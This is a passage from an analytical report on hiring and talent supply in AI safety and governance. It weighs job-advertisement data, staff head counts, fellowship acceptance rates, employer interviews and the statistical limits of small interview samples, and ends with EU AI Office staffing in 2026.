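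These numbers are too small and too old to show what AI safety organisations need now. The study covered companies and nonprofits but not governments, and its interviewees included no engineers or data scientists. But its method would be very useful on the 80,000 Hours data. Someone could read the 414 advertisements tagged as both research and policy and record which ones involve technical work, which the tags don't show.

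A computer search can cover far more advertisements than a person can read, though less carefully. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, searched the text of 1,143 US advertisements for privacy jobs, collected from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of them, and 68 job titles included "AI", such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Yener and colleagues conclude that companies often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs.

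The 51% is probably generous, because it could include advertisements that mention AI only when describing the company. The team also didn't check how accurately its search terms identified duties. The 68 job titles, 6% of the total, are stronger evidence that the job involved AI. Most of these posts probably deal with data protection law and have little to do with catastrophic risk, so they don't belong in a count of AI safety jobs. But they show that searching job titles for "AI governance" or "AI policy" will miss some of the people who apply AI rules inside companies.

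Fernandez Macias and Sostero (2024) also warn, in *Skewed signals?*, that online advertisements are better at capturing formal, standardised skills and tend to exaggerate the importance of soft skills. In the privacy advertisements, Yener and colleagues counted 1,030 mentions of communication and 96 of Python. Good communication probably does matter in these jobs, but hardly any employer would say otherwise, so the count may overstate its importance.

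Counting the skills named in job advertisements is an unreliable way to compare technical and policy work, because the count could easily overlook the tacit knowledge of government that MATS's governance interviewees found missing. That knowledge is much harder to put into an advertisement than a skill such as Python, which an employer can name and a computer can find.

### Jobs missing from the counts

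80,000 Hours often hears from organisations that are keen to hire people with many years or even decades of experience, but suspects they don't publicly advertise many of those jobs. According to the analysis of its listings, senior and leadership posts are also probably heavily underrepresented. This could distort the comparison between fields. If a think tank finds its policy director through personal contacts while a lab advertises for a senior security engineer, only the lab's need will appear in the data.

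One advertisement can also lead to several hires. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) found that the number of vacancies behind each online posting varies between sectors. The European AI Office's call for about 40 contract staff could appear on a job board as one or two listings, as could a think tank's search for one research fellow. If labs hired three people for every advertisement and think tanks hired one, equal numbers of listings would mean three times as many jobs at the labs. Some jobs may also have appeared on the 80,000 Hours board more than once, and a few listings were only invitations to express interest. According to the analysis, these problems are unlikely to have changed the results much, but there was no way to check how often one listing led to several hires or one job appeared twice.

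The choice of employers also matters. 80,000 Hours regularly checks the vacancy pages of organisations it already knows, and takes suggestions from experts, staff and the public. When it knows the employer and the type of job, it normally decides in less than a minute whether to include a post. It says it probably misses jobs at new organisations, at large ones with too many vacancies to review, and outside the US and UK, especially if the advertisement isn't in English.

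That last gap probably affects governance more than technical work. A company in Paris may advertise for a machine-learning researcher in English, but a French regulator that needs a legal adviser will usually advertise in French. The board's share of policy jobs may therefore be too low, particularly for European governments. But the board includes some jobs mainly because they would give people useful experience, so not every policy job it lists contributes directly to AI safety. 80,000 Hours cautions that the number of jobs it lists in an area doesn't indicate how important it considers the area.

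None of these counts shows which posts were hard to fill, because they don't record how many qualified people applied or whether the employer hired anyone. Even repeated advertisements would be ambiguous, because a think tank that advertises for a policy researcher three times in a year may have failed to find anyone suitable or may have hired someone each time and wanted another.

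## Counts of staff, training places and applicants

Counts of staff, trainees and applicants roughly indicate the supply of people for these jobs. They suggest that far more people want to enter the field than it can employ, in both governance and technical work. Yet many employers say that very few of these people are suitable.

### Head counts in 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the field twice. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. If both estimates are accurate, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff increased fivefold.

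Most of the non-technical group work in governance. By McAleese's 2025 organisation labels, 223 of these FTEs were at governance organisations, 161 at research groups such as CSET, 79 at advocacy groups and 26 elsewhere. Many generalists are in the technical count instead, because it includes MATS and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that also runs training programmes.

McAleese found organisations through Google, Gemini Deep Research (an AI search tool) and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. McAleese then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and made an "intuitive guess" at its FTEs. If an organisation also worked on other subjects, McAleese guessed what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety. Some employers are on both the technical and non-technical lists. The UK AI Security Institute is listed with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs,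 and OpenAI with 15 and 10. Anthropic is listed with 40 technical FTEs but isn't on the non-technical list, although a reader pointed out that it has governance staff too.

### Did governance really grow faster?

The two estimates cover different people. In 2022 McAleese was counting researchers, and removed two non-technical organisations from the list after readers said they had no full-time research staff. The 2025 list includes campaign groups such as Pause AI, with 20 FTEs. It also has 45 non-technical entries, compared with 12 named organisations in 2022. Comparing the lists entry by entry shows where the increase from 86 to 489 FTEs came from. (McAleese rounded these totals to 100 and 500.)

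| Reason for the change | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organisations or programmes dating from 2023 or later | +195 |
| Ten organisations that existed before 2022 but weren't on the 2022 list | +107 |
| Higher numbers at the 12 organisations on both lists | +90 |
| Three organisations dating from 2022 that weren't on the 2022 list | +21 |
| An "other" category that appeared only in 2022 | −10 |
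| Total | +403 |

About half of the increase comes from new organisations, the largest being the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs. But at least a quarter comes from adding older organisations to the count, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Some of these may have taken up AI safety only after 2022, but much of the increase is probably due to better coverage.

Some of the growth at the 12 organisations on both lists is doubtful too. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, rose from 4 FTEs to 25. A reader who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about six people, did work relevant to governing the most advanced AI.

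The change in method makes growth in the technical count look smaller than it was. The 2022 total of 277 included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, graduate students and trainees, while the 2025 list includes almost no such people. Without them, the technical count roughly tripled, from 197 to 604.

*How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI*, from January 2023, gives a different starting point. It used a database of people in the field to produce average estimates of 196 FTEs in technical work (range 76 to 536) and 151 in governance and strategy (range 51 to 359). If those averages are right, both kinds of work roughly tripled by 2025, and governance made up about 44% of the field at both dates. However, the ranges are wide enough to include McAleese's 2022 figures as well. Governance has clearly grown, but it is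 uncertain whether it has grown faster than technical work.

The number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar also grew, from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, according to McAleese. Researchers choose these labels themselves, though, and many of the 300 may study subjects such as bias or data protection.

### How large the undercount may be

Most readers who commented on the 2025 figures thought they were too low. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on the list. The same reader said the list left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Others named missing policy organisations, such as Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese agreed that the post counts people at AI safety organisations and uses them as a proxy for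 the field.

One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revision of the 2016 figure, which rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers to over 100. The reader argued that if every new count finds people the last one missed, the true number for 2025 is probably 50% to 100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604.

This argument is weaker than it looks because the new figures assume that every organisation has always been its current size. They therefore count 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. The old figures assumed steady growth, so much of the upward revision for 2016 comes from the change in assumption and does not show how many people the 2025 list missed. The examples from individual employers are better evidence of an undercount, but there are too few to produce a corrected total.

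### Partial figures for 2026

Zurek looked for a reliable 2026 count of everyone working in AI safety, from researchers to operations staff, and didn't find one. In April 2026, Constellation and Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, wrote that a few thousand people were doing research and a few hundred were doing other work, but they didn't explain how they got these figures. Zurek also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

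In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the newspaper columnist Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI labs, or 3.4% of their workforce. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Six months earlier, McAleese had put OpenAI's figure at 25 FTEs. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in that time, so the two probably disagree about which jobs count as safety work.

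Even a perfect head count would show only how many people employers have hired. If governance groups have 500 staff, they may have wanted 500 or 1,000. Knowing how many people are trying to enter the field helps in judging whether supply matches demand.

### Training places

Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They counted about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows in total.

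Kairos and Constellation used the larger figure for technical and policy researchers together, but it is sometimes used as a count of technical trainees. Zurek, for example, quotes it in a discussion of technical training. Zurek separately found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guesses that their graduates number in the "mid-hundreds" each year.

Many people are probably in both figures, because some programmes train both groups. The *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme at Constellation, has one stream for experimental research and another for strategy and governance. If 500 of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows work on governance, the other 1,500 to 2,000 are technical, a ratio of three or four to one. If the figures don't overlap at all, the ratio is between four and five to one.

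The field adds far fewer jobs each year than it has trainees. McAleese estimated growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and about 30% in non-technical ones, which would mean roughly 130 and 150 additional jobs a year. That would leave 12 to 15 technical fellows for each new technical job and about three governance fellows for each new governance job. The exact ratios aren't reliable, because turnover creates other openings and the growth rates depend on the unrealistic assumption about organisations' past sizes. But the number of new technical jobs would have to be several times higher than estimated for technical trainees to have as good a chance as governance trainees.

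Also, not every fellow is a new job seeker. Kairos and Constellation describe a typical research career as a BlueDot course followed by three more programmes, ending with MATS, so one person may be counted several times. Other fellows go back to university. According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If every programme matched that rate, the field would need 1,600 to 2,000 openings a year, more than all the staff McAleese counted in 2025. Zurek suspects the average rate is lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

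### Who applies and who gets in

Zurek found that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. One commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that rates across the field had since levelled off because programmes had grown along with interest. Pivotal, for instance, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS also expanded and announced a move to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026).

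MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the best comparison between technical and governance applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Applicants could choose more than one track, so the rows below overlap.

| Track | Applicants | Reached final stage | Offers | Offers per applicant | Offers per finalist |
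|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical (experimental research) | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% | 8.5% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% | 8.7% |

At MATS, 45% of policy applicants reached the final stage, compared with 38% of empirical applicants. Mentors then chose whom they wanted, and policy finalists were half as likely as empirical finalists to get an offer. Perhaps the mentors thought fewer of them were good enough, or perhaps MATS had few policy mentors, which would mean that it turned away people it could have trained. It is hard to tell which, because MATS doesn't break down the number of mentors by track. An applicant who chose both policy and empirical research may have got an offer for the empirical work.

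At least a few governance fellowships took fewer people than they had room for. Zurek thinks they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. That would be a sign of a shortage, but many technical fellowships also leave places empty despite having thousands of applicants, so the empty places don't show that the shortage is worse in governance.

A fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants probably rejects some people who would have done well. MATS (2026) found that what applicants had submitted explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. The analysis could only include people whom MATS had accepted, who were probably more alike than the whole pool, and this makes any test look less useful.

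### The case for training fewer researchers and more generalists

In the 2025 post that used the leaders' ranking of skills, Chris Clay counted over 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Clay argued that, as a result, many people who now do policy, advocacy or management got into the field by being very good at research, so they may be working in their second-best skill. Someone who just misses the standard for a research fellowship might be much better at government work, but never gets the chance to show it.

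Clay also thought that fellowships give researchers an advantage when they apply for other jobs. If a researcher from MATS and a manager from a technology company both apply to run a team, the researcher can show commitment to AI safety through a fellowship that was also a normal step in a research career. The manager would have to show the same commitment in their spare time.

Kairos and Constellation made a similar case. They said that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while other vacancies attract hundreds of applications but often only 0 to 5 people who meet the core requirements: strong commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The figures come from their own hiring, two years of running training programmes and conversations with about 30 senior people, and they didn't publish a count. They were also announcing the Generator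 Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists.

Their figures on training places are less persuasive. They estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 trainees were preparing to join a few thousand researchers, and about 300 were preparing to join a few hundred people in other work, which is roughly one trainee per existing worker in both cases. The field has many more training places for researchers largely because it employs many more researchers. The case for a shortage of generalists therefore depends on the figure of 0 to 5 qualified applicants.

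Kairos and Constellation say that fellowships already train policy researchers in large numbers, and that the supply of strong ones has improved but is far from sufficient. They also list communications staff who can work on policy, and senior operations staff who know the subject, as hard to hire. They believe there are more good policy ideas than people able to get governments and companies to adopt them. If so, another fellowship for writing policy papers would do little to relieve the worst staff shortage in governance.

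### Can employers train managers from researchers?

The commenter with hiring experience who had disputed Clay's reading of the survey disagreed most strongly. If forced to choose between the two applicants in Clay's example, this commenter would take the MATS researcher. They had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but didn't think they could teach a business graduate enough about the research to set good priorities. A former civil servant who teaches mathematics at university agreed, having once taught technical skills to a group of non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. Clay replied that the first commenter had changed their mind.

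This is a good argument for hiring research managers from among researchers. It is less relevant to a chief of staff, who may never have to choose between two experiments, or to a policy adviser, whose hardest problem may be getting a committee's support. Technical people who move into governance also have a lot to learn, and the MATS interviews suggest that they can't learn it from reading. Training a few good researchers to manage takes them away from research, when there are already too few experienced researchers to supervise junior ones.

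### Employers who disagree about the shortage

Two people trying to move into AI safety from other careers tested these claims in 2026. They contacted about 20 organisations and heard from 12. Their first results came from seven conversations and one written reply, which they describe as eight interviews. One conversation was a follow-up, so there were probably only seven participants. Most worked for field-building or governance organisations.

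Nearly all of them said or implied that they usually hired generalists through personal connections. Open recruitment had often drawn few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. But the head of a small, established research organisation said that hiring generalists was not among its main problems. It had recently filled an operations role through a referral.

The shortage may be real even though one employer is satisfied, because some organisations may not notice it. If there are ten good candidates for 20 posts and the best-connected employers hire all ten, those employers will report no difficulty. The interviewers raised this possibility. They also admitted that they had initially wanted to create a fellowship for people like themselves, which gave them a reason to find a gap.

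The participants disagreed about what makes someone qualified. Some put commitment to AI safety first and would teach the necessary skills. Others cared most about professional skill and thought anyone willing to accept the pay had already shown enough commitment. Several said a capable senior professional could learn what they needed to know about AI safety in a few weeks. One organisation had hired someone with no background in the field to build relationships with other institutions, and that person soon made a large difference. A commenter who used to run a small AI safety organisation doubted that a few weeks would be enough without a lot of individual teaching.

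### Experienced people who can't get in

The same pair did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and people who work on recruitment. The professionals came from technology, policy, law, government and other fields, and averaged 15 years' experience. Most had found the project through its first article, which probably attracted people with complaints.

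Many had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and unpaid projects. One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven could no longer keep going. Others gave up applying and started their own projects.

Employers had a mixed view of the applicants. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to move to the next stage, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0 to 5. At another organisation, however, people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well. Both accounts could be right about similar groups of people, because the hiring manager was judging applications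 while the other organisation was judging work.

A public health specialist with over 20 years' experience, much of it in US government, commented that several people in AI safety had told them former officials were too rigid and bound by rules. Yet the governance employers MATS interviewed said most candidates lacked direct experience of government. The specialist may have heard this criticism from different employers, but it could still put off some of the people governance groups most want.

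### How a shortage can exist with hundreds of applicants

Much of the conflict disappears once an employer has several requirements. Suppose that, of 670 applicants for a post, 30% are competent enough, 25% are strongly committed and 10% know the field well. If these qualities are unrelated, about five people have all three. If the employer drops the third requirement because it thinks a good recruit can learn about AI safety on the job, it has about 50 candidates. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why it matters so much whether learning the field takes weeks or years.

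Many people also apply for several jobs. Suppose ten organisations each have one vacancy, and the same five qualified people apply to all of them, along with hundreds of unqualified people. Each organisation sees five good candidates and would not think at first that it had a serious problem, but at least five of the posts will stay empty. The unqualified applicants get ten rejections each, and it looks to them as if nobody is hiring.

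Employers may overlook qualified people too. Interviewees said reviewers spent between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each applicant. Some applicants now use AI to produce CVs that match the advertisement perfectly, and one recruiter found that several couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. This gives employers more reason to rely on referrals, which makes it harder for honest applicants without contacts to get hired.

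A new training programme helps with only some of this, because although it can teach people about the field and give employers better evidence of their abilities, it also has to reject some applicants. According to *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* (2026), BlueDot held a panel that May on how much the field needs generalists, and some of the frustrated attendees had just been turned down by the Generator Residency.

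Nobody has published an equivalent of the 0 to 5 figure for governance. The 445 people who chose the policy track at MATS show plenty of interest, but they were applying for training. An employer looking for someone to brief a Senate committee might find that very few of them had the right experience.

### Technical talent in IT consultancies

Another way to measure supply is to look for people who could do the work but have never applied. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) did this for IT consultancies in *How much technical talent is there?*, with funding from Coefficient Giving. They screened 2,121 companies and found 403 that offered machine-learning services, which together had about 3.27 million employees.

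The team scored employees' LinkedIn profiles using keywords and language models, and tested both methods on 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand. A statistical model then combined the scores into an estimate for each company. The median estimate was 1,121 people capable of technical machine-learning research, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. That is nearly twice the number of technical FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list.

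The interval is wide because these people are rare, at about one employee in 3,000. In the test, the final method correctly rejected 92.6% of the unsuitable profiles, but wrongly accepting 7.4% of 3.27 million people would produce about 240,000 false matches. The model has to correct for such errors using assumptions about how common researchers are in consultancies, so its estimates are wrong when those assumptions are wrong. For Anthropic, where the team also lacked language-model scores, the model estimated nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 staff.

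To see whether consultancies could do the work, Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, many from outside the 403. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in summer 2025. These eight had to program a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge in stages, add it to existing code and report their results. Three companies scored above 90% and got a full recommendation, two got a conditional one and three got none. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30% to 40% on the same task, but much stronger models have come out since.

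The trial shows that some consultancies can do demanding technical work, but it doesn't show that 1,121 people are available. Most of the companies approached didn't apply. Small companies often had no spare staff, and large ones wanted bigger contracts. Even the good consultancies preferred an outside researcher to set the direction and decide what counted as success, so hiring them would do little to help organisations whose senior researchers are already overstretched.

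Schons and colleagues didn't look for policy talent, and their method would be harder to use for it. A researcher could use LinkedIn to find people who have worked for a legislature or a regulator, then exclude those in the wrong country. But a profile seldom shows whether someone changed a policy, or whether the change was good. In a work trial, candidates might read an evaluation report and write a memo on a draft bill, though this would not test whether officials trust the candidates enough to talk to them.

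There may well be a similar reserve of policy people. Two of the career changers with at least 25 years' experience each, one from international policy and one from government, said they knew groups of colleagues who were considering a move into AI safety. Some interviewees also thought recent job losses in government had left experienced people looking for work with a purpose. Nobody in the study tried to estimate how many of these people could do the jobs governance groups need to fill.

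## How far small samples can be trusted

MATS left governance organisations out of its 2024 analysis for lack of data, though yams and colleagues thought they might publish more later. In its late 2025 update, MATS Research warned that fewer of its 23 interviews were about governance than about technical work, but it didn't say how many.

*Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023), the main study of governance employers, doesn't give its sample size either. A reader asked how many people Clarke had interviewed, but nobody answered under the post.

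### What five interviews can miss

The calculations below split MATS's 23 interviews into five governance interviews and 18 technical ones. This split is only an illustration, since nobody outside MATS knows the real numbers. The calculations also assume that the interviewers picked employers at random, which they didn't, so the results are a best case.

If 20% of governance employers can't find anyone who understands export law, the chance that a randomly chosen employer doesn't have this problem is 0.8. A study with five randomly chosen employers would therefore have a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of missing the problem entirely. With 23 employers, that chance falls to 0.8^23, or less than 1%.

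| Share of employers with the need | Chance that 5 interviews miss it | Chance that 23 interviews miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 9% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 8% | Under 0.01% |

This assumes that every employer with the need mentions it. If only half do, a need shared by 20% of employers is as easy to miss as one shared by 10% who all mention it.

Small samples are slightly more reliable in governance because the field is small. Stephen McAleese's 2025 count included 45 non-technical organisations. If nine of them had a particular hiring need and an interviewer picked five of the 45 at random, the chance of missing all nine would be 31%, compared with 33% in a very large field where the same share had the need.

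Unanimous agreement in a small sample can overstate how common a need is. If five out of five interviewees report the same need, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all employers who have it runs from 48% to 100%. The lower end is 48% because, if that share of employers had the need, five chosen at random would all have it about 2.5% of the time, the usual cut-off. All five could therefore report a need that only about half of employers have. If 23 out of 23 agreed, the interval would start at 85%.

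The precision of a comparison between two groups is limited by the size of the smaller one. If about half of the people in MATS's 18 technical interviews and half of those in its five governance interviews name a need, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.96 times the square root of 0.25/18 + 0.25/5, or 50 percentage points in either direction. The formula is rough for a group as small as five. Most of that uncertainty comes from the five governance interviews. Increasing the technical interviews tenfold, to 180, would shrink the margin only to 44 points, while adding 13 governance interviews, for 18 in each group, would shrink it to 33.

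Even a big difference can be hard to tell from chance. Suppose all five governance employers complain that applicants lack experience, compared with nine of the 18 technical employers (50%). In total, 14 of the 23 employers complain, so five employers picked at random from the 23 would all be complainers about 6% of the time. Most researchers would want that figure below 5% before they claimed a difference.

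### Whom the interviewers chose and who answered

More interviews would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't correct a bias in how the interviewers found people.

MATS chose organisations using its own understanding of the field, which makes this a purposive sample. This approach can ensure that a sample of only 23 people includes labs, funders and governments, whereas a random draw could easily miss one of them. But it also excluded any employer MATS had never heard of. This probably matters more for governance than for technical work, because MATS mainly trains researchers and is likely to know the governance employers who hire researchers. It is less likely to know the head of a ministry unit who recruits lawyers through a civil service competition.

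Suppose that 30% of all governance employers value research skills most, but that the share is 70% among those MATS knows. Interviews with a hundred of the employers MATS knows would give an estimate close to 70%. The margin of error would be about nine points, but the estimate would be about 40 points too high for governance employers as a whole.

Some of the people whom interviewers do approach never reply. The two career changers who studied generalist hiring approached about 20 organisations, but probably only seven took part in their first results. Suppose six of those seven had reported a shortage. If none of the other 13 organisations had one, the true share among the 20 would be 30%, and if all of them did it would be 95%. (At least five more interviews were under way when the pair published, so not all of the 13 had refused.)

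The direction of this kind of bias is hard to guess. An organisation that has just failed to fill a post may be more willing to give an interview than one that hired easily, but the worst-affected organisations may be too short of staff to spare anyone. The pair thought their project was more likely to exaggerate the problem than to understate it, partly because conversations about a gap tend to have more substance than those about the lack of one.

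Non-response may also affect Barnes's 2025 survey, which received 38 responses. It hardly matters if the survey went to 45 leaders, but it could matter more than anything else about the survey if it went to 300.

A single employer can also dominate a sample, as the UK AI Security Institute did among the public-sector job advertisements. Interviews usually count each employer once, whatever its size, so they can give large employers too little weight. If four think tanks each have one vacancy for a policy analyst and one ministry has 30 vacancies for lawyers, 80% of the employers want analysts, but 88% of the jobs are for lawyers.

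### When several reports share a source

Reports on hiring in AI safety often agree, but many draw on the same people. Zurek warns in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the review relies heavily on a few people and organisations that publish a lot. Its section on grantmakers relies on staff of Coefficient Giving, and all the other sections rely on MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd.

Kidd set the scope of the 2024 MATS study and edited it, gave guidance on the 2025 one, was the source for an 80,000 Hours article on overlooked roles, and commented on a draft of Zurek's review. Barnes ran the leader survey and supplied the data for Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026). The career changers who studied generalist hiring also commented on the review. Such feedback is proper and catches mistakes. But when five of these publications report a shortage of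 research managers, they provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence, because some of the same people contributed to several of them.

Interviews provide less information when people's answers are related. If any two people's answers have a correlation of r, n interviews are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, if 23 interviewees read the same forum and go to the same conferences, and their answers have a correlation of 0.2 as a result, their interviews are worth about four independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the 23 interviews to the equivalent of about 11.

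Much of the research on whether the field needs training comes from organisations that provide it, including MATS, BlueDot, Kairos and Constellation. Both MATS reports end by inviting donations, and in both MATS thanks its donors for helping it keep the staff who wrote the reports. Those donors include Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, in both cases.

This doesn't make the findings wrong. Training providers talk to employers regularly and have good reason to learn what they want, since a programme whose graduates can't get jobs will eventually lose its applicants. Their findings are more credible when they go against the provider's own interests. MATS mostly trains people early in their careers, so it had nothing to gain from reporting that employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical work. In 2024 it also suggested, based on its own applicants, that the field was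 attracting too many inexperienced connectors. Those claims deserve more trust than its statement that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring, which may well be true but is what a fellowship would be likely to say.

### Employers who don't exist yet

The 2024 MATS study surveyed current employers, so it left out organisations that haven't been founded yet and couldn't show how many connectors the field needs.

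The problem is at least as serious in governance. In McAleese's 2025 count, 40% of non-technical FTEs were at organisations and programmes that started in 2023 or later. Even unbiased interviews with every governance employer in 2022 would have missed all of those jobs. For example, the European AI Office wanted people who knew EU product law, a need that think tanks might not have mentioned in 2022.

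Funders know a little more about this than employers do, because they see proposals for new organisations and can tell when a promising one has nobody to run it. But they see only the ideas that people bring to them.

### What small interview studies do well

Researchers who specialise in interviews would object to much of this arithmetic. They usually want to find out what kinds of problem exist and how they arise, and a sample that can't give a reliable percentage can still be good enough for that.

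In a small interview study, Clarke explains that policy development is hard to staff because it takes two abilities that people rarely have together. A survey of 500 employers could have found that policy developers were scarce without finding out why. Readers can also check this explanation against cases they know. However, Clarke says that employers don't necessarily endorse the post's lists of useful skills, which the interviews only informed, so some of the reasoning is Clarke's own.

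One interview can also disprove a general claim, such as that every organisation struggles to hire generalists. The head of one small research organisation said this was not among its main problems.

For about fifty years, the usual advice on how many interviews to do has been to continue until saturation, as Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) explain in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*. The sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for researchers who were building theories from interviews. Most people now use the term more loosely, for the point where new interviews add little or nothing to the answer to the research question.

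Guest and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether further interviews are still producing new themes. The researcher first analyses a fixed number of interviews and counts the distinct themes. After each further batch, they divide the number of new themes by that first total and stop once the result is 5% or less. An Australian study of aged care homes, *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, used the method on interviews with residents' relatives. New themes fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth.

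In a study of governance employers, the first four interviews might produce 20 themes. If the next two added three new themes, that would be 15% of the original 20, and the interviewer would continue. If the two after that added one, that would be 5%, and the interviewer could stop after eight interviews.

The number of interviews needed depends on how alike the interviewees are. Vasileiou and colleagues' *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (2018) describes three teams' tests of this. One team analysed 60 interviews with fairly similar people on a narrow subject and found no new themes after the twelfth. Another looked for themes that cut across several sites and cultures, and needed 20 to 40 interviews. A third reached saturation at the 17th interview and recommended choosing the size of a first batch in advance, say ten, then continuing until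 a set number of interviews in a row, say three, produce nothing new. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is still no agreed minimum.

Saturation is a fair stopping rule if the interviewees have similar jobs, the question is narrow and the researcher chose the rule before starting. Even then, a need shared by 20% of employers has a 5.5% chance of never coming up in 13 interviews, and one shared by 10% has a 25% chance. Most of the protection against missing a need comes from the first ten interviews, because any three interviews will miss a need shared by 20% of employers about half the time.

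Governance employers include lab policy teams, Washington think tanks, campaign groups, US agencies and EU regulators, which recruit different people under different rules. If each of these five types needed about a dozen interviews, a full study would need about 60. MATS did 23 interviews for technical and governance employers together.

Interviewers can also reach saturation too early if the people they talk to know each other. Twelve friends of the same programme director may have stopped raising new points by the fourth interview, while an official outside their circle would have raised something none of them had thought of.

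Neither MATS nor Clarke reported whether their interviews had reached saturation. The career changers acknowledged that they had stopped their first round because of a deadline and had done too few interviews.

Saturation also can't show how common a need is. Fifteen good interviews may show that governance employers complain about a lack of government experience, slow clearances and low pay, but they won't show whether low pay is a problem for a tenth of employers or nine-tenths.

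### Which findings have aged

Clarke's and MATS's interviews, Barnes's survey and Zurek's count of advertisements had all ended by March 2026. The 2024 MATS study's first author advised readers to treat its priorities as valid for "at least a few months". Governance has changed a lot since mid-2026, more in some places than in others.

The biggest change is in Europe, where the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers of the most capable models, test those models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 from late September.

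That is probably too few. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, said over 150 people were needed and blamed slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't compete with private AI salaries. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Commission then appointed a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and had no direct experience of AI safety.

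It is less clear how fast the Commission is hiring. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. The existing unit is almost exactly that size, so AP may have counted current staff as new hires.

Companies also have more to do. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data. Somebody at each company has to collect the documents and check the answers, since a misleading answer can lead to a fine. Clarke's lab contacts described work on company policy and internal persuasion. A lab interviewed today might put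 regulatory compliance first, though it could also pay a law firm for that work.

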